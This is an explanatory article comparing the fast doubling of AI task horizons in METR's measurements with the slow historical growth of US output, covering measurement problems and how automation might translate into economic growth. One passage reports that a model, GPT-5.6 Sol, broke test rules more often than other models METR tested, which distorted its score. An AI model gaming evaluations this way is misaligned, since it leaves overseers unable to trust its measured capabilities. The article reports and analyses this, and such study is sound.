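# AI task horizons and economic growth: whether fast-doubling capability can lift a slow-growing economy

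## Two growth rates: AI task length and economic output

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that a country produces. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a rate that doubles it every 35 years. By contrast, the *task horizon* of leading artificial intelligence (AI) models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The task horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time. Economists and AI researchers disagree widely about whether this rapid progress can speed up economic growth. The forecasts in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of added annual growth over a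 decade.

### Rates and doubling times

A quantity that rises by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. Each year's gain is a percentage of a larger base, so the gains themselves get bigger: an income of $50,000 that rises 2 percent a year gains $1,000 in the first year and about $1,200 in the tenth. The doubling time follows from the rate. If g is the yearly rate, written as a fraction, the doubling time T in years is

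T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

With g = 0.02, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0198, or 35 years. A common shortcut, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, is accurate only for low rates. At 100 percent a year, it gives 0.7 years, but the true doubling time is one year.

A doubling time can be converted into a yearly growth rate by raising 2 to the number of doublings in a year. A doubling time of 131 days gives 365 / 131 = 2.79 doublings a year, and 2 to the power 2.79 is 6.9, so the horizon grows nearly sevenfold in a year, a growth rate of about 590 percent. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would reach seven hours after a year and about 48 hours after two. METR's longer series, which starts in 2019, has a doubling time of 196 days, or a factor of 3.6 a year. Because the number of doublings is an exponent, moderate uncertainty about the doubling time produces large uncertainty about the yearly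 rate. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to between an elevenfold and a fivefold rise each year.

Economists usually plot US income on a ratio scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples and steady exponential growth is a straight line. METR plots task horizons the same way. Both lines are close to straight, but the task horizon grows by as large a multiple in a little over four months as income does in a generation.

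### What the output figures measure

The usual measure of output is gross domestic product (GDP). The Bureau of Economic Analysis glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)* defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced within the country, minus what producers used up in making them. A loaf sold to a household counts, but the flour the baker bought to make it does not count again. Growth figures are also adjusted for inflation. Dividing GDP by population gives GDP per person, the common measure of living standards.

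GDP per person can rise simply because people work more hours. Labour productivity removes that effect by dividing output by hours worked. It still leaves open why an hour of work yields more than it used to: the worker may have better machines, or more training, or the firm may have found a better way of doing the job. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the last of these. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook sets out the calculation, which goes back to the economist Robert Solow:

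TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

The shares are the fractions of total cost that go to capital and to labour. TFP is therefore a residual, the growth left after statisticians account for the measured inputs. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". It includes the effects of better technology, better management and the movement of resources to more productive firms.

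Output in the private nonfarm business sector grew by an average of 2.9 percent a year from 1987 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Hours worked grew by 0.9 percent a year, so labour productivity grew by 2.0 percent. TFP growth accounted for 0.9 percentage points of that, and more capital per hour and a more skilled workforce accounted for the rest.

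If companies buy servers and output rises only by the growth in capital multiplied by capital's share of costs, labour productivity increases but TFP does not change. A forecast that AI will add half a percentage point to TFP growth therefore differs from a forecast that it will add half a point to GDP growth, but writers often compare the two as if they were the same.

Even TFP has more than one definition. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, attributed 80 percent of the growth in US output per hour between 1948 and 2013 to TFP, a much larger share than in the official figures. Much of the gap arises because better technology leads firms to install more machines, and Jones attributed the resulting growth to technology, whereas it is counted under capital in the official method.

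### The long record of 2 percent

Jones's series for GDP per person starts at around $3,000 in 1870 and passes $50,000 by 2014, in 2009 dollars. That is nearly a 17-fold rise, or about four doublings in 144 years. Growth averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929, 2.50 percent from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82 percent from 1973 to 1995. At those rates, GDP per person doubles every 28 to 40 years. It fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its old peak.

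Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those years, and none of them visibly changed the trend. Computing is the closest parallel to AI because it also improved exponentially and very fast. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observed that a desktop computer now has 100 million times the transistors people had available in the 1970s, while the people who use it are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A gain of that size over fifty years is a doubling roughly every 23 months, and the economy grew slowly throughout that period.

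One reading of this is that great inventions do little for growth. Jones prefers another. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, and that growth would have slowed without a succession of major inventions, each of which kept it at 2 percent. In the talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he acknowledged that AI might simply be the next such invention, enough to sustain the trend for another fifty years. He called that the pessimistic view and said he was persuaded that this time could be different.

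The line is also straight only over the period the chart covers. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States, income per person doubled between the year 1 and 1820, then grew by 1.24 percent a year until 1900 and by 1.94 percent a year from 1900 to 2006. Growth at the frontier has sped up before, by more than a factor of ten, and someone extrapolating in 1750 from the previous 150 years would not have predicted it. The American record is good evidence that a powerful general technology can leave the growth rate unchanged, but weaker evidence that every such technology must, because it comes from one country in one era.

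### From a longer horizon to more output

The two growth rates measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it does not describe how long an AI system works on its own, and that a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. A rise in the horizon from four hours to eight means that AI can do harder tasks. It does not measure how many such tasks the economy contains, what anyone would pay for them, or whether anyone has used AI to do them. METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, in part because its tests consist mainly of self-contained software problems with clear success criteria.

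GDP, by contrast, is a sum of values that includes haircuts and hospital care as well as code. Goods and services are weighted by price, so something that becomes abundant and cheap can shrink as a share of the total. Jones pointed out in his San Francisco talk that spending on computers fell from about 3 percent of GDP to 2 percent over 25 years, even as computers spread everywhere.

There is also a difference of range. A horizon can go on doubling without limit, in principle. The share of work that AI can do stops at 100 percent. Past some point another doubling brings no new work within reach at all, so the growth rate of the horizon cannot carry over unchanged into the growth rate of anything in the economy. Whatever effect it has must pass through several steps:

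1. A longer horizon lowers the human-only share, meaning the share of work, counted in hours, that AI cannot yet do. By how much depends on how working hours divide between short tasks and long ones, and on whether progress in software carries over to other work.
2. Firms put some of the new capability to use. The automation rate is the fraction of tasks still done by people that passes to machines in a year, in actual production, and it can trail far behind what the machines are able to do.
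3. Automated tasks become cheap and plentiful, and output rises. The size of the rise depends on the tasks that remain with people and on how badly production needs them.
4. Some of the automated work is research. If AI speeds up the discovery of ideas, including ideas for better AI, the gains feed back into every earlier step.

Growth can be lost at each of the first three steps, and only the feedback through research can restore it. Windows on Theory's essay *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* compares METR's trend with the 35-year doubling of income, and reduces the question to whether exponential growth in capability will also make the unautomated fraction of tasks shrink exponentially. This describes the first half of the problem well, but it leaves out how much output responds when that fraction shrinks, which much of the economists' doubt is about.

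### Bottlenecks or explosion

Forecasts are hard to compare because some describe a one-time rise in the level of output and others a change in its yearly growth. If AI makes the economy 10 percent more productive over ten years and has no further effect, annual growth rises by about one percentage point for that decade, then returns to its old rate. AI Frontiers compares a projection by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, with scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia in which GDP grows by up to 18 percent a year. It calls the difference 25-fold, but that figure comes from dividing an annual rate by a ten-year total. As annual rates, the two differ more than 200-fold.

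People who predict explosive growth expect a huge and lasting increase in the growth rate. Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* describes explosive growth as a sustained period at ten or more times the usual rates in rich economies; other writers set the threshold at 30 percent a year. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* gathers several predictions of this kind from people in or close to the AI industry. The table converts them to doubling times, along with Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year. Cunningham (2025) lists that estimate among more conventional forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*.

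| What grows | Rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US output per person since 1870 | 2% | 35 years |
| The same trend plus Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Output, according to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–15% | 5 to 7 years |
| Output, according to the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Output in the 2030s, according to Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic | 100% | 1 year |
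| Task horizon since 2023 | about 590% | 131 days |

Even the highest of these predictions has output growing far more slowly than the task horizon. The argument for them is mostly that AI could do research. In the past, the supply of new ideas has depended on the number of people looking for them, which grows slowly. If AI systems can look for ideas too, the research workforce grows with the supply of computer chips. A richer economy can afford more chips, so economic growth leads to more research and still faster growth.

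Economists on the bottleneck side accept most of that mechanism but dispute its speed. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model an economy in which machines take over tasks in research as well as in ordinary production, and growth accelerates. But some tasks are "weak links" that production cannot do without, and as long as people still perform some of them, slow improvement in those tasks holds back total output. When Jones and Tonetti let AI continue the broad historical pattern of automation, growth reached only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they had the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes exploded around 2060. Economists who hold the bottleneck view can therefore accept an eventual explosion, but they deny that one would follow soon after AI becomes good at most things.

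*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement among the experts it surveyed primarily to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will progress. An economist can therefore accept METR's trend in full and still expect growth of 2.5 percent.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks that models like Jones and Tonetti's will not persuade the optimists because they contain little that is specific to AI. The models pool all ideas into one stock, so they don't separately represent AI systems that improve AI systems, and they don't let firms aim research at the tasks that hold production back. Coey quotes the economists' standard reply, "It takes a model to beat a model", and grants that proposing extensions that add these features is far easier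 than building them.

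## How the doubling time is measured and how firm it is

The 131-day doubling time comes from the slope of a line through the task horizons of 11 leading models, plotted against their release dates. METR estimates each horizon from people's completion times and AI systems' success rates on the same tasks. Errors can enter at every stage. Some would make all the horizons too long or too short without changing the doubling time, while others would change it.

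### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR's current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks and times them. A task usually gets around four attempts, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no valid human time for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's figure instead. The professionals are new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a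 newcomer two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably finish sooner.

An AI system then makes six separate attempts at every task, working alone with a set of tools. METR reviews the runs for rule-breaking and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

This is a logistic curve that starts near 100 percent for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. A more capable system has a higher α, and β determines how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. At 50 percent success the left side is zero, so the task horizon is the length at which log₂ t = α/β. At 80 percent the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80 percent horizon is 1.39/β doublings shorter.

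That gap can be large. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two figures are 3.4 doublings apart, which implies a β of about 0.4. On such a curve, the model would complete about 71 percent of one-hour tasks and a third of sixteen-hour tasks. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at very similar rates. If the gap stays at 3.4 doublings and the horizon doubles every 131 days, AI will take about 15 months to go from 50 to 80 percent success on tasks of a given length.

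An AI system with a 50 percent success rate on tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83 percent of cases, a system's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected from METR's curves if the attempts were independent. Something other than length makes some tasks hard for a given system, and trying again seldom helps.

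METR's last step is to plot the horizons against release dates on a ratio scale and fit a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

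### Estimates of the doubling time

METR's first set of 170 tasks and its successor, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave different doubling times for similar periods. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Task set | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
| First set | since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| *Time Horizon 1.1* | since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
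| First set | since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| *Time Horizon 1.1* | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster under both task sets when the starting date is later. Switching to the new set also cut the doubling time by a fifth for models released since 2023. METR traced this to lower estimates for older models and higher ones for recent models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The new doubling time of 131 days is only just inside the old interval. METR adds that the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two sets overlap substantially, so the change is larger than it looks from the intervals.

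The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the models from before 2023, so the two estimates rest partly on the same data.

In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The length of task that leading models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites an article in The Information. That doubling time, about 110 days, means about tenfold growth in a year and is near the fast end of the interval METR gave in January.

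### Measuring beyond 16 hours

To estimate where a system's success rate crosses 50 percent, METR needs both tasks the system usually completes and tasks it usually fails. The best models now complete most of the tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1*, so few of the second kind remain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take humans eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

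The shortage of long tasks matters more because the curve slopes gently. With a β of 0.4, the horizon doubles or halves when the success rate near the crossing changes by ten percentage points, which is about three of the 31 long tasks.

The intervals have widened accordingly. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace since 2023, the horizon would take nearly 16 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. Even so, the result made her think that her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 had been much too low.

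METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it scored the runs in which the model broke the rules of the test. METR detected a higher rate of rule-breaking in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It usually counts such runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them raises the estimate to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives a horizon of more than 270 hours.

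The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day pace. METR considers none of them robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but an estimate interpreted using the trend can't also count as evidence for it.

### Task length and difficulty

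METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by estimating the relation from the data. They used item-response theory, a method from the scoring of standardised exams that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers were the 26 AI systems and the questions were METR's 228 tasks.

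Difficulty rose steadily with the time tasks take humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can handle three-minute tasks therefore needs little extra ability to handle 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase, is much harder. The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used, although many of the differences were small relative to their uncertainty.

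The correction matters most for GPT-4-generation systems, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these systems' revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into hours. When they rescaled the points to fit METR's chart, the points nearly matched METR's published horizons, and came closer than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of steadily rising ability than of task length. Ability and horizons have risen together because difficulty levels off over only a short range of task lengths, and nothing guarantees that this will continue for tasks of weeks or months. If difficulty levels off again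 at those lengths, horizons will rise quickly with little gain in ability, and if it steepens, horizons could stall while the models keep improving. A forecast that extends METR's line to month-long tasks assumes that neither will happen.

### Errors of level and errors of slope

If every METR horizon were three times too long, each point on a log scale would be too high by the same distance, so the slope of the line and the doubling time would be unaffected. An error that is larger for recent models than for old ones would change both.

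When horizons double this fast, errors in their estimated length shift a forecast only slightly. METR treats each human completion time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14 percent. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, since someone who gave up would have needed longer. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Each of these variations changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

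Errors of slope compound. Over five years, a doubling time of 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 16,000, while one of 196 days multiplies it by about 640. Most of the weak points in METR's data could have an effect of this kind, because they are concentrated among long tasks, and only recent models depend on those:

- Experts guessed the lengths of most of the longest tasks. If the guesses run high, recent horizons are too long and the true doubling time is slower than METR's.
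- If newer models break the rules more often, the way METR scores those runs moves the end of the line and not the beginning.
- METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people. They would finish sooner, so the recorded lengths of hard tasks would be too short and the true doubling time would be faster than METR's. ErnestScribbler could not check for this and has asked METR for the data.

A modest bias in recorded task lengths can make the measured doubling time too short. If recorded length is inflated by an extra 10 percent with each doubling of true length, a measured doubling time of 131 days corresponds to a true one of 149 days.

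### Work outside the test

METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from very different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons double at the same rate in both, a field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's is about 6.6 doublings behind, or a little under two and a half years. But in some fields task length does not predict AI success, so a horizon has little meaning there, however quickly the models are improving. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that how long a task takes humans did little to predict AI success in understanding video. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found it a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

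Software work also differs from software tests. METR's tasks have clear success criteria, which makes them easier to use in training as well as in testing. METR found earlier that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The November update includes tasks that call for judgement. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved here too, with the best moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Ratings like these can't yet give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

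Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between tests and real work is large and growing. He compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google, taken from *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) and a Google report on one of its models. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the most capable model available in September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI estimated about 12 minutes.

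If the factor of 33 were purely an error of level, real work would follow the same path as the tests about 22 months later. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and Naam inferred the METR side of the comparison from an index of many other benchmarks. Real assignments may also include some that nobody could complete. Even a modest share of those would push the 80 percent horizon down to very short tasks, because the system could fail few others and still reach 80 percent. The factor of 33 is therefore rough, but METR's own results on messy work show a gap in the same direction.

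### If growth in computing power slows

The trend could slow even if it has been measured perfectly. AI companies have increased the computing power they use for research and training, known as compute, at a steady exponential rate that they may not be able to sustain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how a slowdown in compute growth would affect task horizons.

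In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. After a while, algorithmic quality grows at a fixed multiple, r, of the growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues then use the fact that horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model this requires a power law, in which 1 percent more training compute always lengthens the horizon by the same γ percent. The result is

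horizon growth = γ × (1 + r) × compute growth

where both growth rates are continuous ones, so that halving them doubles the doubling time. If compute grew half as fast, a doubling time of 131 days would become 262.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had kept training methods largely the same. A single value of γ accounted for 91 percent of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call this result consistent with the theory but not decisive.

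The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at close to its past pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay is seven years at 80 percent success. Delays are longer for longer horizons and higher success rates because more of the progress needed to reach them would come after the slowdown begins.

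The model assumes a constant doubling time of seven months, but METR's later estimates cast doubt on that. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute grew at a roughly constant rate through 2025. If horizons began growing faster in 2023 or 2024 while compute growth stayed the same, better training methods must explain the difference, and compute growth is a less reliable guide to future horizons. Better methods might partly offset a slowdown in compute growth, or their gains might run out before the slowdown begins.

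They also assume that only compute limits algorithmic progress, which rules out AI systems improving the algorithms without a matching increase in chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own research work probably explained most of the speed-up. If that contribution keeps growing, the doubling time could hold steady or shorten even as compute growth slows.

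## From longer tasks to a larger share of work

When the task horizon doubles from four hours to eight, AI can then do tasks that take people between four and eight hours. The human-only share falls by 20 percentage points if people spend 20 percent of their working time on such tasks, but by only one point if they spend 1 percent. METR's trend shows how fast the horizon doubles, but there is little data on how people divide their working time between short and long tasks.

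### Halving the tasks that remain

In an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak assumes that within a single industry or job, the fraction of tasks that take a person at least T hours is proportional to 1/T. Half as many tasks would then take at least two hours as take at least one. If AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, the share of tasks left to people halves each time the horizon doubles.

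Barak rounded the doubling time to six months. At that rate, AI would need two years, or four halvings of the remaining share, to get from half of an industry's tasks to 31 out of 32 (97 percent). With METR's doubling time of 131 days, it would need about 17 months.

The result depends on the shape of the distribution of task lengths. Barak compared the logarithm of a task's length to a chess rating, and assumed that the number of tasks above a given rating falls exponentially as the rating rises. He noted that chess players' ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, which thins out faster at the top. If the logarithms of task lengths also followed a normal distribution, each doubling of the task horizon would remove a larger fraction of the remaining tasks than the one before.

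Barak called his assumption "very rough and not really justified". He considered the result extremely aggressive, because it covers what AI could do but not whether anyone uses it that way. Over the past 80 years, by contrast, the share of tasks done by machines grew slowly and roughly in a straight line. His six-month doubling time implies AI would automate 75 percent of the remaining tasks each year. He thought about 9 percent might be more reasonable.

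### Tasks and hours

Barak counted tasks, but the human-only share is a share of hours, and the same assumption gives a very different answer in hours.

Suppose, for illustration, that the number of tasks of around length T falls as 1/T from one minute to 2,000 hours, about a working year. There are then half as many tasks of around two hours as of around one hour, but each takes twice as long, so the two groups take the same total time. Working hours are therefore spread evenly across doublings of task length. There are 16.9 doublings between one minute and 2,000 hours, so each covers 5.9 percent of all hours.

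| Task horizon | Tasks left to people | Hours left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 1.7% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 0.2% | 47% |
| 40 hours | 0.04% | 33% |
| 2,000 hours | 0% | 0% |

An AI system with a one-hour horizon could do 98 percent of the tasks in this imaginary economy, but people would still have two thirds of their work. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, the human-only share would fall by 16.5 percentage points a year and reach zero after about six years. Automation grows linearly here because the horizon grows exponentially, so the straight lines in Barak's historical charts are compatible with exponential progress in machines, although the line in this example is far steeper.

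### Tadepalli's conversion formula

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, weights tasks by hours from the start. He models AI research alone, because he wants to know whether automating it could make AI progress self-sustaining. He makes four assumptions:

1. Each research task has a single measure of difficulty, the time a human expert needs to complete it.
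2. An AI system can do every task up to its horizon, h, and none beyond it.
3. A task counts in proportion to the hours it takes, so the automated share is the fraction of all hours that lie in tasks no longer than h.
4. Above some length h₀, the hours follow a Pareto distribution. Each time the length doubles, the fraction of hours in still longer tasks falls by the same factor.

If S(h) is the human-only share when the horizon is h, the fourth assumption gives

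S(h) = S(h₀) × (h / h₀)^(−k)

and it follows that

rate at which the human-only share shrinks = k × growth rate of the horizon

where both rates are continuous ones. The tail index k is higher when fewer hours lie in very long tasks. Each doubling leaves people with a fraction 2^(−k) of the work they had before. At k = 1 it halves their work. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling covers about 60 percent of what remains. His range of 0.52 to 1.87 corresponds to between 30 and 73 percent.

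An index based on hours is one lower than an index based on task counts, because longer tasks are fewer but each takes more time. Barak's 1/T law has an index of 1 when counting tasks and 0 when counting hours, so the illustration needed an upper limit of 2,000 hours. Without a limit, the longest tasks would contain nearly all the work.

### How well the data fix the tail index

The figure of 1.31 comes from 96 of METR's tasks, all of which people have completed in timed attempts. Half of them take less than about 25 minutes. Only 15 take more than four hours, but those 15 account for 74 percent of the total hours. Tadepalli fits his curve to them alone.

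The Pareto index depends heavily on where the fit begins, though it would change little if the hours followed a Pareto distribution. The index is 0.52 when the fit starts at one hour, 0.73 at two hours and 1.31 at four. A likely cause is that the data stop at 18.5 hours, the longest time in the sample. Most of METR's longest tasks have lengths that are only an expert's guess, so Tadepalli left them out, which makes long tasks look rarer than they are.

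The effect is large enough to undermine the estimate. If task counts followed Barak's 1/T law and the data stopped at 18.5 hours, Tadepalli's method would still return an index of 1.31. His alternative fit, which counts tasks instead of hours, would return 1.73, close to the 1.74 it returned on METR's tasks. The 15 tasks are therefore as consistent with linear automation as with AI automating 60 percent of the remaining work at each doubling.

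METR also chose its tasks to test AI systems, so their mix of lengths may not match the mix in AI research, let alone the whole economy. Tadepalli points out that no comprehensive list of AI research tasks exists. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and weighted them by staff time, but has published only totals.

He checked his estimate against two other sources. One was a METR study of 246 open-source software issues that developers had worked on, which gave an index of 1.87. METR had asked the developers for issues of two hours or less, so the study has few long tasks. The other was GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Half of its tasks take an expert at least four hours, a quarter take at least eight, and the longest takes 605 hours. Those figures give an index of 1.34, close to his main estimate, but that index is based on the number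 of tasks. An index based on hours of work would be about 0.34, below the bottom of his range, and each doubling would cover about 21 percent of the remaining work.

Freelance work suggests yet another shape. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9, in line with a random sample of Upwork jobs. The times follow a log-normal distribution, the bell curve on a ratio scale that Barak had in mind for chess players. With that median and mean, projects longer than about 73 hours account for half of the hours. If AI could do every project shorter than its horizon, going from one hour to two would add only 0.3 percent of the hours to what it could do, and going from eight to sixteen would add 8 percent. A doubling centred on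 73 hours would add 20 percent, and later ones would add less and less. Automation would start slowly, speed up for several doublings and then slow down, even with a constant doubling time.

The table compares these possibilities, using the 131-day doubling time.

| Assumed distribution of work | Remaining human-only work covered by one doubling | Covered in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/T law, counting tasks | 50% | 86% |
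| Pareto tail in hours, k = 1.31 | 60% | 92% |
| Pareto tail in hours, k = 0.52 | 30% | 63% |
| Pareto tail in hours, k = 0.34 | 21% | 48% |
| 1/T law up to 2,000 hours, counting hours, from an 8-hour horizon | 13% | 35% |
| Log-normal freelance projects, counting hours, from an 8-hour horizon | 8% | 39% |

The historical automation rate is about 1.7 percent a year. At that rate, the tasks left to people would halve every 40 years. Even the slowest row in the table is about 20 times faster. But the historical figure covers tasks that machines actually took over in production, while the table covers what AI would be capable of, assuming it could do every task shorter than its horizon. Experience with AI so far gives good reason to doubt that assumption.

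### Why hour-long work survived hour-long horizons

In May 2025 the best AI systems had horizons of about an hour. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Ho (2025) asked why so few hour-long tasks had been automated. Most emails take far less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write their own. Ho, who works at the research organisation Epoch AI, acknowledged that people might be underusing AI but put more weight on three limits of the systems themselves.

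A horizon is specific to the field in which it was measured. Ho noted that if researchers had chosen chess in the early 1990s, they would have found that computers had horizons of hours or days. By contrast, the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, took people a median of about 112 seconds, and the best system in 2025 completed little more than 40 percent of them. If horizons differ this much between fields, the share of work that only humans can do will fall more gradually across the whole economy than in any one field, because fields will reach a given horizon years apart.

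Real work also often needs success rates of 95 percent or more. Ho calculated that the one-hour horizon, measured at 50 percent success, would shrink to less than a minute at 99 percent. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5 gives less than ten seconds, although its 50 percent horizon is nearly five hours. These figures are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR's human professionals completed only about half of the hour-long tasks, but Ho replied that many of them had given up early or lacked the right expertise, partly because of how METR paid them.

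If horizons at every success rate grow equally fast, requiring higher reliability delays automation but does not change its pace. Based on the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, AI would reach 99 percent success on tasks of a given length about four years after it reached 50 percent.

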